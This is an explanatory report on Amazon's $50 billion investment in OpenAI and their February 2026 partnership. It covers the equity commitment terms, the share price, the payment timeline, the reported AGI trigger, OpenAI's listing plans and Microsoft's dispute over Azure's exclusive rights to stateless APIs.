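# Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI and the partnership of February 2026

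## The agreement of February 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the two companies signed a multi-year commercial partnership. Amazon would pay $15 billion at the start and $35 billion later. OpenAI agreed to spend a further $100 billion over eight years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing and software over the internet, and AWS gained the right to sell certain OpenAI products to its own customers. By early August Amazon had paid the whole sum, which gave it about 5% of OpenAI according to Webrazzi's *Amazon, OpenAI'a taahhüt ettiği 50 milyar dolarlık yatırımı tamamladı* (2026), a Turkish news report. The agent service that the companies set out to build together has taken longer. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) listed it as available in public preview,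 which lets customers try a product before its full release. OpenAI's use of Amazon's own Trainium chips, a large part of the computing contract, only begins to increase significantly in 2027, as Amazon told investors with its first-quarter results.

### The companies and what a cloud provider does

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the common good. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported its value as $852 billion. The company that signed with Amazon, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter includes a public purpose. The relevant part of Amazon is AWS, its cloud computing business. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, has reported that Amazon supplied computing to OpenAI at its founding, before Microsoft became OpenAI's main partner.

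An AI developer needs computing power to train a model, which means adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and needs more each time somebody uses the finished model, which is called inference. Both require very large numbers of specialised chips, in buildings with enough power and cooling to run them. A cloud provider buys the land, power, chips and networking equipment, builds the data centres and rents out the computing capacity. It has to commit the money early. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC (2026) in a joint interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Amazon invests 18 to 24 months before it can earn anything from new capacity, and that it planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026. AWS was already renting computing capacity to OpenAI under a $38 billion contract of November 2025, which included hundreds of thousands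 of chips, according to OpenAI (2025).

Cloud providers also sell other companies' software. AWS customers, for example, can use AI models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. A bank that keeps its records on AWS can use a model there under its existing security rules and billing, and the model's developer gets a customer it might not have reached alone. In its second-quarter results for 2026, Amazon put AWS's annualized AI revenue at more than $25 billion. OpenAI's new commitment of $100 billion over eight years averages $12.5 billion a year, about half that amount.

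The companies state the size of the chip order in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant, according to GeekWire. At full use, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips would therefore draw the output of roughly two such plants. Power is a convenient unit because it often limits how large a data centre can be and lets people compare orders for different makes of chip. But it is a loose measure of useful work, because newer chips generally do more calculation with the same electricity. OpenAI's commitment covers both Trainium3 and the later Trainium4, so the amount of computing that 2 gigawatts provides could differ considerably depending on the mix.

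### Stateless and stateful use of a model

Much of the product side of the deal depends on the distinction between a model and an agent. A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces a response. Developers reach it through an API, a defined way for one program to call another. An agent is a model that uses software tools, such as a database or a payment system, to carry out a task over many steps.

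A stateless API keeps no record of earlier requests, so each request must contain everything the model needs. Suppose a shop uses a model to handle complaints. Its software sends the model a complaint that order 4417 arrived broken and the customer wants a refund, along with the shop's refund policy. The model replies that the order qualifies for a full refund. If the software's next request contains only "Write to the customer and confirm this," the model won't have the order number, the policy or its own earlier answer. The software must resend the complaint, the policy and the model's reply with the new instruction. If the model looked up the order in a database in between, the software must resend the result too. By the twentieth step of a long task, the software is resending whatever still matters from the previous nineteen.

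In a stateful arrangement, the service, rather than the shop's software, stores the earlier exchange. The software sends the new instruction with a label identifying the task, and the service adds the earlier exchange. The model still has to read that exchange to use it.

The saving is small for one refund, but it grows when an agent works for hours, uses several tools, waits for a manager's approval and has to resume after a fault. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) argued that stateless APIs leave each development team to work out how to store state, call tools, handle errors and resume long tasks. The Stateful Runtime Environment, which OpenAI would build with Amazon, was to take over that work. It would carry forward the task's history, the state of the tools and workflow, and the limits on what the agent may do.

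The distinction also mattered legally, because Microsoft held the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's stateless API, through its Azure cloud. Altman said on the day of the announcement that this would continue, VentureBeat reported. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a runtime environment fell outside Microsoft's right. Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal aims to leapfrog Microsoft* (2026) was more cautious, reporting that the partners would have to structure the product carefully to avoid a breach. The caution was reasonable because a stateful service still has to call a model, and an engineer can draw the line between the service and the call in more than one place.

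### The five parts of the announcement

Amazon and OpenAI published the announcement in nearly the same words. It has five parts.

| Part | What Amazon provides | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $50 billion: $15 billion at first, then $35 billion once OpenAI meets certain conditions | Series C Preferred Stock, a class of OpenAI shares that converts to common stock if the company goes public |
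| Stateful Runtime Environment | AWS infrastructure, sale through Bedrock, a link to Bedrock AgentCore (AWS's services for running agents), and a share of the development work | The models that power the system, and a share of the development work |
| Distribution of OpenAI Frontier | A sales channel to AWS's customers | The right to be the only outside cloud provider that distributes Frontier, OpenAI's platform on which organisations build, deploy and manage teams of agents |
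| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, through AWS | A commitment to use that capacity, as part of the additional $100 billion of spending with AWS |
| Custom models | Products in which to use them, and developers who adapt them | Models that Amazon's teams can tailor for applications that serve Amazon's customers |

The companies gave dollar figures only for the investment and the computing. They did not disclose how they would divide revenue from the runtime or Frontier, or what Amazon would pay for the custom models, which it would use alongside its own Nova models. OpenAI would rent Trainium chips partly to meet demand for the runtime and Frontier, so a business that buys an OpenAI agent from AWS adds to the computing that OpenAI needs from AWS.

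Amazon's $50 billion was the largest share of a $110 billion funding round. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and Nvidia, the chip maker, put in $30 billion each. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion with it.

### The talks and the stated aims

Reports of a deal had circulated for more than two months. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) examined a possible Amazon investment of $10 billion. By 29 January 2026 the reported figure had risen to $50 billion. Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) cited a person with knowledge of the talks, who said that Amazon might also sell OpenAI more computing and use OpenAI's models in its own products. A day later Sharecast News (2026) summarised reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* that Jassy was leading the negotiations with Altman and that OpenAI was seeking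 up to $100 billion at a valuation of as much as $830 billion. The final round was slightly larger than $100 billion, and Amazon's share matched the reported maximum of $50 billion.

The two companies had been in contact for much longer. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for the later $35 billion, refers to a mutual nondisclosure agreement of May 2023. This is evidence of confidential discussions of some kind nearly three years earlier, though it doesn't show what they were about. Jassy told CNBC only that the two chief executives and their teams had been talking "for a while", and that Amazon had already counted on the deal when it announced its $200 billion spending plan.

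Altman gave a shortage of computing power as a main reason for the partnership. He said OpenAI had looked at the growth ahead and "realized we did not have enough compute to support that". As a sign of demand, he cited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose use had grown about 30% in the previous week. He also expected Amazon to bring new customers and spoke warmly of the products the companies would develop together.

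Jassy said that OpenAI would be one of the "very big winners" in AI and that the shares would yield a good return over a long period. Many AWS customers wanted to run services on OpenAI's models, Jassy said in the announcement, and OpenAI's order meant that the two largest AI laboratories were now betting on Trainium. Amazon also holds a stake in the other laboratory, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AWS had trailed Microsoft and Google in AI and had competed mainly on price and infrastructure, according to Axios, which saw a further motive in offering a new type of agent service that AWS's rivals did not yet sell.

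Jassy and Altman agreed that Trainium would save OpenAI money, but they described the saving differently. Jassy, speaking for the seller, claimed "30 to 40% better price performance" without naming the chip he was comparing Trainium with. Amazon repeated the figure on its site. Altman restated it as chips that are 30 to 40% less expensive, which is a stronger claim. If a dollar buys 30 to 40% more computing, the cost of a fixed job falls by about 23 to 29%. At the scale of this contract, the difference runs to billions of dollars.

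They were vaguer about other terms. The interviewer, Andrew Ross Sorkin, asked how long Amazon's exclusive rights would last and how much revenue it expected from OpenAI. Jassy replied that the relationship was long term. When Sorkin asked again how long the exclusivity would last, Altman deferred to Jassy on timelines, and neither gave a date.

### Which contracts are public

Most of the contracts remain private, so they settle few of these questions. Amazon filed a Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of the announcement. Companies listed in the United States use this form to disclose important events. Amazon attached one contract, the equity commitment letter for the $35 billion, and removed several of its terms as confidential. The missing terms include the event that would oblige Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, the conditions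 concerning the commercial agreements, and the definition of a material breach.

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes the two commercial contracts in a single sentence. One is mainly for AWS to supply cloud services to OpenAI. The other, the Joint Collaboration Agreement, makes OpenAI's models available in certain services to Amazon and on AWS. The equity letter also refers to an AWS Private Pricing Addendum, which, judging by its name, covers what OpenAI pays for computing, and to an Investment Letter between OpenAI and the Amazon subsidiary that bought the shares. Amazon did not attach the two contracts, the addendum or the Investment Letter.

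Under the equity letter, Amazon's duty to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares would end if either side validly terminated the Joint Collaboration Agreement. GeekWire pointed out that outsiders could not tell how firm this commitment was, because they had no way of knowing how the agreement could be terminated. Amazon has since paid in full, but the length of the exclusive rights, the division of revenue and the price of the computing are still unknown.

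A stock market listing by OpenAI could fill some of the gaps, since companies that go public in the United States must normally file their material contracts. They too may redact them, however. OpenAI submitted its listing papers confidentially in June 2026. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The expected date has since moved to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

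## How Amazon's $50 billion was committed and paid

Amazon committed the money under two agreements. In the first, it agreed to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March 2026 as one of several investors in OpenAI's funding round, provided that certain closing conditions were met. The second, the equity commitment letter, covered the other $35 billion. Amazon told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it could buy these shares whenever it chose, and would have to buy any that remained if OpenAI met certain milestones or went public. The commitment was to expire on 31 December 2028. Amazon finished paying in late July 2026, while OpenAI was still a private company.

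### The number of shares and their price

The buyer is Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC, a Nevada subsidiary of Amazon. Under the letter that Amazon filed, this subsidiary would first buy 21,812,252 shares of Series C Preferred Stock and then 50,895,254 more. The second block had a total price of $34,999,999,447.98. The price per share appears only in another contract, which Amazon did not publish, but it follows by division:

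$34,999,999,447.98 ÷ 50,895,254 shares = $687.6869 per share, or about $687.69

The first block fits the same price. At $687.6869 each, 21,812,252 shares cost $14,999,999,960, which is $40 short of $15 billion. The second block falls $552.02 short of $35 billion because, as GeekWire pointed out, the share price doesn't divide evenly into that sum. Both shortfalls are smaller than the price of one share, so each block is the largest whole number of shares Amazon could buy without exceeding the round sum. Amazon agreed to buy 72,707,506 shares in all.

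The letter gave Amazon the right to buy OpenAI shares at a fixed price of $687.69 each, so it could wait and still pay that price even if their value doubled by 2028. It had less protection if their value fell, because a milestone or a listing would oblige it to buy at the same price.

Amazon also had some protection if OpenAI later sold stock cheaply to others. Such a sale can entitle existing preferred shareholders to convert their shares into common stock at a better rate. The same improvement would apply to Amazon's second block of shares, including any it had not yet bought when the rate changed.

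### Three routes to the second payment

The $35 billion purchase could come about in three ways, each with its own timetable.

| Route | What starts it | How much Amazon buys | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's choice | Written notice from Amazon, before any listing | All or any part of the remaining shares | The sixth business day after the notice |
| Mandatory Funding Event | Notice from OpenAI that the event has occurred, before any listing | All the remaining shares | Five business days after Amazon receives the notice |
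| Public listing | Notice from OpenAI that it intends to list | All the remaining shares | Four weeks after the notice, or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later |

Under the first route, Amazon could buy in as many instalments as it liked and could start the process with an email. OpenAI could postpone a purchase by up to 20 further business days if it had reasonable regulatory grounds. If there was an agreement to sell OpenAI to another company, Amazon would no longer have to buy, but it could still choose to do so up to two business days before the sale went through. It would then pay $687.69 a share for shares that might be worth more to the acquirer.

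Under the second route, OpenAI had two business days to report that it had reached the milestone, and Amazon then had five to pay, so $35 billion could fall due about seven business days after the milestone. If OpenAI reported it late, Amazon still had to pay but got one extra day for each day of delay.

Under the listing route, Amazon had to buy the shares four weeks after OpenAI gave notice or five business days after it publicly filed its registration statement (Form S-1), whichever was later. Suppose that Amazon had still not bought the shares in 2027, and that OpenAI gave notice on Monday 1 March and filed on Monday 5 April. The two dates would be 29 March and 12 April, so Amazon would have to buy on 12 April. OpenAI had to give notice at least six weeks before it expected to list, so the money would normally arrive before the shares began trading. If regulatory approval or another condition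 delayed the purchase until after the listing, Amazon would receive common stock at the same effective price, and would make an immediate paper gain if the market price was higher.

### Conditions, guarantee and damages

Even a mandatory purchase depended on closing conditions, which Amazon could waive. Certain basic statements OpenAI had made about itself in the share purchase agreement had to remain true in all important respects. Its other statements could be wrong only if the errors would not seriously harm the business. OpenAI had to have kept its promises to Amazon under the investment contracts, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify all this in writing. Regulators had to have given the necessary approvals, and OpenAI could not be in bankruptcy or have signed an agreement to sell itself. Amazon redacted two further conditions, one about a "Specified Event"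 and one about the commercial agreements.

If a regulatory approval was missing or the condition about the Specified Event was not yet satisfied, the purchase would be postponed rather than cancelled, until five business days after the problem was resolved. If the law allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, it had to buy those and remained committed to buying the rest.

A subsidiary set up to hold an investment may own little else, so OpenAI also obtained a guarantee from the parent company, Amazon.com, Inc. The parent promised to pay if the subsidiary did not, and OpenAI could claim from the parent without suing the subsidiary first. The parent also confirmed that it had assets worth more than the obligation.

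If one company broke the agreement, the other could ask a court to enforce the purchase or sale. It could also claim money, but only up to $35 billion minus whatever Amazon had already paid under the letter. After Amazon's first purchase of $13.7 billion, that limit fell to about $21.3 billion. The limit did not apply to intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, and claims under the commercial contracts did not count towards it. Amazon would not owe OpenAI for lost profits or other indirect losses. Delaware courts would hear any dispute, without a jury.

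The right to a court order was probably worth more to OpenAI than the right to damages. If Amazon had refused to buy the shares, OpenAI could still have sold them to somebody else, so a court might have awarded it far less than $35 billion in damages. An order to complete the purchase would have required Amazon to pay the full amount.

### How the commitment could end

The commitment would end on 31 December 2028, or earlier if Amazon paid in full or the Joint Collaboration Agreement was validly terminated. It would also end early if a Specified Event had occurred before OpenAI went public and had not ended within 12 months of the listing.

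That last provision tied the investment to the commercial partnership. If the Joint Collaboration Agreement had ended before Amazon paid all of the $35 billion, OpenAI would have lost its claim to the unpaid money and Amazon its right to buy the remaining shares at $687.69, so both had a financial reason to keep the agreement in force. That reason ended when Amazon paid in full, because the provision cancels only purchases that have not yet taken place. It would not require Amazon to return its shares, or OpenAI the money, if the companies ended the agreement now. The unpublished Investment Letter between them may link the investment to the partnership in other ways.

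### What Amazon redacted

Amazon marked the missing text as private and "not material", meaning not important enough for investors to need it. Some of the gaps nevertheless concern whether and when Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion. Apart from email addresses, they are:

- the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event, and a passage at the end of the clause that requires Amazon to buy after one
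- the definitions of a Specified Event and of its termination, and the closing condition that concerns them
- both parts of the closing condition on the commercial agreements
- the definition of a Material Breach, which probably belongs to that condition, since none of the readable conditions uses the term
- the definition of the regulatory approvals that Amazon needed.

The remaining text offers some clues about the Specified Event. OpenAI had to tell Amazon within two business days after OpenAI's senior managers learned of one, and it also had to report when the event ended. A purchase delayed by the event could then go ahead. The Specified Event therefore looks like an obstacle to the investment, perhaps a legal problem, while the Mandatory Funding Event looks like an achievement. In its summary for the SEC, Amazon used the words "specified milestones" for whatever would oblige it to buy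 before a listing.

### The reports of an AGI trigger

On 25 February, before the companies signed, the technology news site The Information reported that $35 billion of Amazon's investment could depend on one of two milestones, OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities. Its sources, three people involved who had communicated with OpenAI executives, said the terms were still under negotiation. Sharma relayed the story for Reuters in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Reuters could not immediately verify it, and neither company had immediately answered a request for comment.

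Much of that report proved correct. Two days later the companies confirmed the split into $15 billion and $35 billion, and Amazon's filing confirmed that a listing would oblige it to buy. The valuation of $730 billion before the new money was also correct. This makes the sources more credible on AGI, but the negotiators could have changed or dropped the AGI term in the last two days. The unredacted parts of the signed letter do not mention AGI, and the redacted event could equally be a level of revenue, a product launch or a result on a technical test.

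Altman was asked about AGI in the joint CNBC interview on the day of the announcement.

"We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," Altman replied. GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone was not AGI. But his answer ruled out only deals in which a partner loses something once OpenAI reaches AGI, and GeekWire noted that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contains an AGI clause. The Information had described the opposite arrangement, in which reaching AGI would bring OpenAI another $35 billion. Altman could truthfully have given the same answer whether or not the letter contained such a trigger.

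In August, 张 gave a similar description in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, which relayed a *Financial Times* report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It listed the two triggers as a listing and a major breakthrough in AI technology. The breakthrough could mean AGI or something more modest, and the description may come from the February reporting. The evidence suggests that the two sides discussed an AGI trigger, but whether they signed one is unknown.

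### The payments

Amazon made the first payment on time. Its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), records that it had invested $15.0 billion in OpenAI by 31 March and that the $35.0 billion commitment was still outstanding.

The rest followed in at least two parts. 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news brief on the second-quarter report that Amazon filed on 31 July, puts the investment at $13.7 billion from April to June and $21.3 billion after 30 June. At $687.69 a share, these sums bought about 19.9 million and 31.0 million shares, which together make up the second block. OpenAI received the last of the money in the final week of July, according to the *Financial Times* report that 张 relayed.

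### Whether OpenAI had met the milestones

In the February announcement, OpenAI and Amazon said that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Press accounts suggest that Amazon paid it even though OpenAI had not met its milestones. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд*, on a Russian technology site, reported that Amazon had paid ahead of schedule. 张 reported that neither trigger for the payment had occurred.

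The listing trigger did not force Amazon's purchase. It could require Amazon to buy only after OpenAI had publicly filed a registration statement. OpenAI had submitted one confidentially in June, but it was still a private company when Amazon paid.

The milestone trigger is harder to assess because nobody outside the companies knows what it is. But a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, and by the end of June it had bought only about 39% of them. Only the first route, Amazon's free choice, allowed a partial purchase. The simplest explanation is that Amazon used its right to buy early, at least for the $13.7 billion.

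A milestone could still have played a role in several ways. If the law had allowed Amazon to buy only some of the shares, a mandatory purchase could have begun with those. The redacted passage in the clause on mandatory purchases might also contain an exception, and the companies were free to agree on different dates. Or Amazon might have bought the first part by choice, and OpenAI might then have reached the milestone in July, which would have required Amazon to invest the last $21.3 billion. The payment figures are consistent with this last possibility, but the *Financial Times* report contradicts it and no evidence supports it.

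Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "conditions", which can mean either the milestones or the closing conditions. The milestones determined when Amazon had to buy. The closing conditions, such as regulatory approval, applied to every purchase, including a voluntary one, unless Amazon waived them. So the closing conditions may well have been met even though OpenAI had reached no milestone. Payment shows only that each closing condition was met or waived.

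According to 张, people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Amazon agreed to put in the full sum only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. Amazon bought none of the second block before April, which is consistent with that account. The terms of the letter suggest other reasons, though no executive has confirmed them. Waiting would not have lowered the price, and paying early removed the risk that Amazon would lose its right to buy if the Joint Collaboration Agreement broke down. Once OpenAI began preparing a listing in June, Amazon could also expect to have to buy the shares fairly soon anyway.

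### The funding round and the size of Amazon's stake

Amazon's $50 billion made up 45% of the $110 billion round that OpenAI announced in February. Much of that total was to be paid later. Only $15 billion of Amazon's share had a fixed payment date, and SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay their $30 billion in three instalments over the year, according to Sharma's account of a report by The Information.

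The round was also still open. GeekWire reported that OpenAI expected more financial investors to join. Microsoft had not yet taken part, though it had an option to. OpenAI was later valued at $852 billion. If its valuation before the investment was still $730 billion, investors put in or promised $122 billion, which is $12 billion more than OpenAI had announced. Amazon's share of the round would then be about 41%.

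The same valuations allow a check on the reported stake of about 5%. Dividing what Amazon paid by the value of OpenAI after the investment gives a higher figure:

- $50 billion ÷ $840 billion = 5.95%, using the round as announced
- $50 billion ÷ $852 billion = 5.87%, using the later valuation

For $50 billion to buy exactly 5% of OpenAI, the company would have to be worth $1 trillion after the investment. At a valuation of $852 billion, $50 billion buys 5.87%, which rounds to 6%, so rounding doesn't explain the 5% figure. At $687.69 per share, the $852 billion valuation corresponds to about 1.24 billion shares. If Amazon's 72.7 million shares were exactly 5% of the company, there would be about 1.45 billion shares.

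张 gives no calculation for the 5%, and Amazon declined to comment on the figure, so the gap remains unexplained. New shares from OpenAI's next funding round cannot account for it, because that round was reported complete more than three months after the 5% figure.

### OpenAI's listing plans and Amazon's shares

OpenAI disclosed its confidential IPO filing on 8 June and said it had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and its rival Anthropic had filed a week earlier (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*).

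The listing date then slipped. In August Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer who had signed the equity letter for OpenAI, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Dina (2026) added in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic was overtaking it on revenue. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, telling Fortune that OpenAI had much to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together, Ma reported. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions did not cause the delay.

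Meanwhile, OpenAI turned to private investors again. Soon after Altman's statement, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. By 6 November, OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Six days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion. The $1.25 trillion valuation is 47% above the earlier round's $852 billion. The new money makes it easier for OpenAI to delay a listing.

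The delay matters to Amazon because a listing would give it a public market in which to sell its shares. A listing, or any other transaction that lets shareholders turn their holdings into cash or tradable stock, would also convert Amazon's preferred shares into common stock. Amazon expects a customary lock-up after a listing, 钛媒体 reported, citing the second-quarter filing. During a lock-up, which often lasts about six months, existing shareholders may not sell. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, as now expected, and the lock-up lasts six months, Amazon could not sell on the market before the second half of that year. Securities law would still restrict its sales after that.

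## What OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed

Amazon bought its shares under contracts with OpenAI alone, but what AWS could sell depended on an older contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and $10 billion in early 2023, according to Reuters (Tanna, 2026). Microsoft also held rights over where OpenAI rented computing, who could sell OpenAI's models and who could build on the technology behind them. The two companies changed those rights in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. They have not published the full contract, so outsiders have to work from short summaries that differ in wording.

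### Microsoft's rights before October 2025

Until January 2025, Microsoft was the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft (2025) then announced that it had exchanged this exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI could look for capacity at a rival such as AWS but had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it instead. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training models. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft for business customers, notes that OpenAI was still able to use a competitor, agreeing in the summer of 2025 to run services on Google's cloud.

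OpenAI also could not develop products jointly with third parties, GeekWire reported. That restriction would have ruled out the Stateful Runtime Environment wherever it ran. GeekWire thought these two restrictions were one reason Amazon and OpenAI, which had signed a nondisclosure agreement in 2023, did not reach a deal sooner.

OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure.

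### The restructuring of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement. Microsoft supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and held about 27% of it afterwards, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI (2025) listed the other terms, several of which removed obstacles to a deal with Amazon.

Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent computing from anyone without offering Microsoft the order first. In turn, OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, two and a half times what it would promise AWS in the February deal. The companies did not say over how many years OpenAI would spend the money. The following month, OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with AWS.

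OpenAI could also develop some products with third parties. Any cloud provider could offer these joint products unless they were API products, which only Azure could offer. This condition later caused most of the trouble.

OpenAI's ordinary API stayed exclusive to Azure until OpenAI reached AGI, which a panel of independent experts would have to verify. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the company's earnings call the next day that the exclusivity would last until AGI or the end of 2030 at the latest. From the start, OpenAI could give US national security agencies access to its API on any cloud. It could also release some models with open weights, which anyone could download and run.

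### The joint statement of 27 February 2026

On the day that OpenAI and Amazon announced their partnership, Microsoft and OpenAI published a statement of their own. They wrote that the day's news changed none of the October terms, and that their agreements had "always contemplated" collaborations such as the one with Amazon. The statement, as Microsoft (2026) published it, contained five terms that limited the Amazon deal or gave Microsoft a part in it:

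- Azure remained the only cloud provider for stateless APIs that give access to OpenAI's models. Customers could buy these from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI.
- Azure would host any stateless API call to an OpenAI model that resulted from OpenAI's work with a third party. The companies named Amazon as an example.
- Azure would continue to host OpenAI's own products, including Frontier.
- Microsoft kept its exclusive licence to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products.
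- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers.

Because of the last term, Microsoft stood to earn something whenever OpenAI made money through AWS.

The companies insisted that nothing had changed, but their October summary referred to API products and non-API products, while in February they wrote of *stateless* APIs. The difference mattered for the runtime because developers would presumably reach it through some kind of API. Under the October wording, Microsoft could call the runtime an API product developed with a third party, which only Azure could offer. An API that keeps its state seems to fall outside the exclusivity as worded in February. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell whether it had contained the narrower term all along and the companies had left it out of the October summary, or whether Microsoft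 had accepted a narrower reading by February.

### One agent task under both readings

Even the narrower wording left a problem, because a stateful service makes its calls to a model one at a time. If a manufacturer asks an agent on AWS to check a supplier's invoice for 500 valves, the agent might call the model four times.

| Call | What the runtime sends to the model | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
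| 1 | The instructions and the invoice | A request for the purchase order |
| 2 | All of the above and the purchase order | A request for the warehouse's delivery record |
| 3 | All of the above and the record, which shows 460 valves | A message asking the supplier about the missing 40 |
| 4 | All of the above and the supplier's answer, two days later | A recommendation to pay for 460 |

Between the third and fourth calls, the runtime keeps the history while the model does nothing for this customer.

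OpenAI could argue that the manufacturer bought one stateful product. The manufacturer gave one instruction and received one recommendation, and it could not buy the second or third call separately. It paid for the stored history, access to its own databases and limits on what the agent could do, none of which comes with a stateless API. In February the companies described the exclusive APIs as something customers purchase, which suggests that Azure's exclusivity covered APIs sold to customers and not every internal step of a different product. The companies would also have had little reason to write "stateless" if Azure had exclusive rights over all APIs.

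Microsoft could answer that each of the four requests in the table contains everything the model needs, and that the model would handle them in the same way if four different customers had sent them. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft considering suing OpenAI over Altman's recent deal with Amazon* pointed out that even an ordinary chatbot works like this. Neowin's *Microsoft is threatening to sue OpenAI over its $50 billion Amazon deal* reported that Microsoft argued along these lines, saying nobody could practically build a business system on this scale without stateless calls underneath. The February statement supported Microsoft's argument, since OpenAI had agreed that Azure would host "any stateless API calls" resulting from its work with Amazon. That wording applies to calls, whoever makes them, rather than to the product a customer buys.

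AWS could have satisfied both sides by running the runtime, storing the history and operating the tools while sending all four calls to Azure. But the companies apparently planned something else. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AWS deal may undermine Microsoft's Azure exclusivity rights*, which summarised a report by The Information, described a runtime that would run OpenAI's models entirely on AWS, without the versions that Microsoft hosted. AWS would sell tools for building AI applications but not the model API itself. The February announcements also suggest this plan. OpenAI said that it would use Trainium chips partly to meet demand for the runtime, and it said on the same day that Azure would host stateless calls arising from its work with Amazon. If Trainium chips were to run the runtime's models, both statements could be true only if the runtime's calls did not count as stateless API calls.

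OpenAI's reading is harder to defend for very short tasks. If a customer could send the runtime a single question, with no tools or history, and get the model's answer straight back, AWS would in effect be selling the stateless API. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this objection. A person familiar with its position told the *Financial Times* that the arrangement gave no backdoor access to the stateless mode, according to *Microsoft weighs lawsuit over OpenAI's $50 billion AWS Frontier deal*, Particle News' summary of the newspaper's reporting. For that to be true, the product would have had to prevent customers from using it as a plain model.

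Based on the published wording, Microsoft had the stronger case about the individual calls. OpenAI had agreed to the sentence that names Amazon, and the runtime was the main thing it was building with Amazon. But the sentence could have applied to other parts of the deal, such as Amazon's own applications calling a custom OpenAI model. A court would also have looked first at how the contract defined an API call. If the definition covered only outside requests through OpenAI's public interface, a runtime that ran the model directly on AWS's machines might not have made any API calls.

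### The threat of legal action

On 18 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaking its contract with Microsoft. According to Tanna, Microsoft executives thought the technical approach was not feasible and would violate the "spirit, if not the letter" of the agreement. The three companies were talking and hoped to settle the dispute before Frontier launched on AWS.

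A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We will sue them if they ..." The person added that if Amazon and OpenAI wanted to bet on the creativity of their lawyers, "I would back us, not them."

Microsoft's official reply was milder than the threat to sue, which came from anonymous sources. Reuters could not verify the story at first. In its updated report, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), a Microsoft spokesperson repeated the February sentence about stateless APIs and said the company was confident that OpenAI understood "this legal obligation". Amazon and OpenAI had still not replied.

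Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Amazon had told its staff never to use certain wording about what the runtime does. The instruction doesn't show which reading of the contract was right, but it suggests that Amazon thought a careless description could be used against it.

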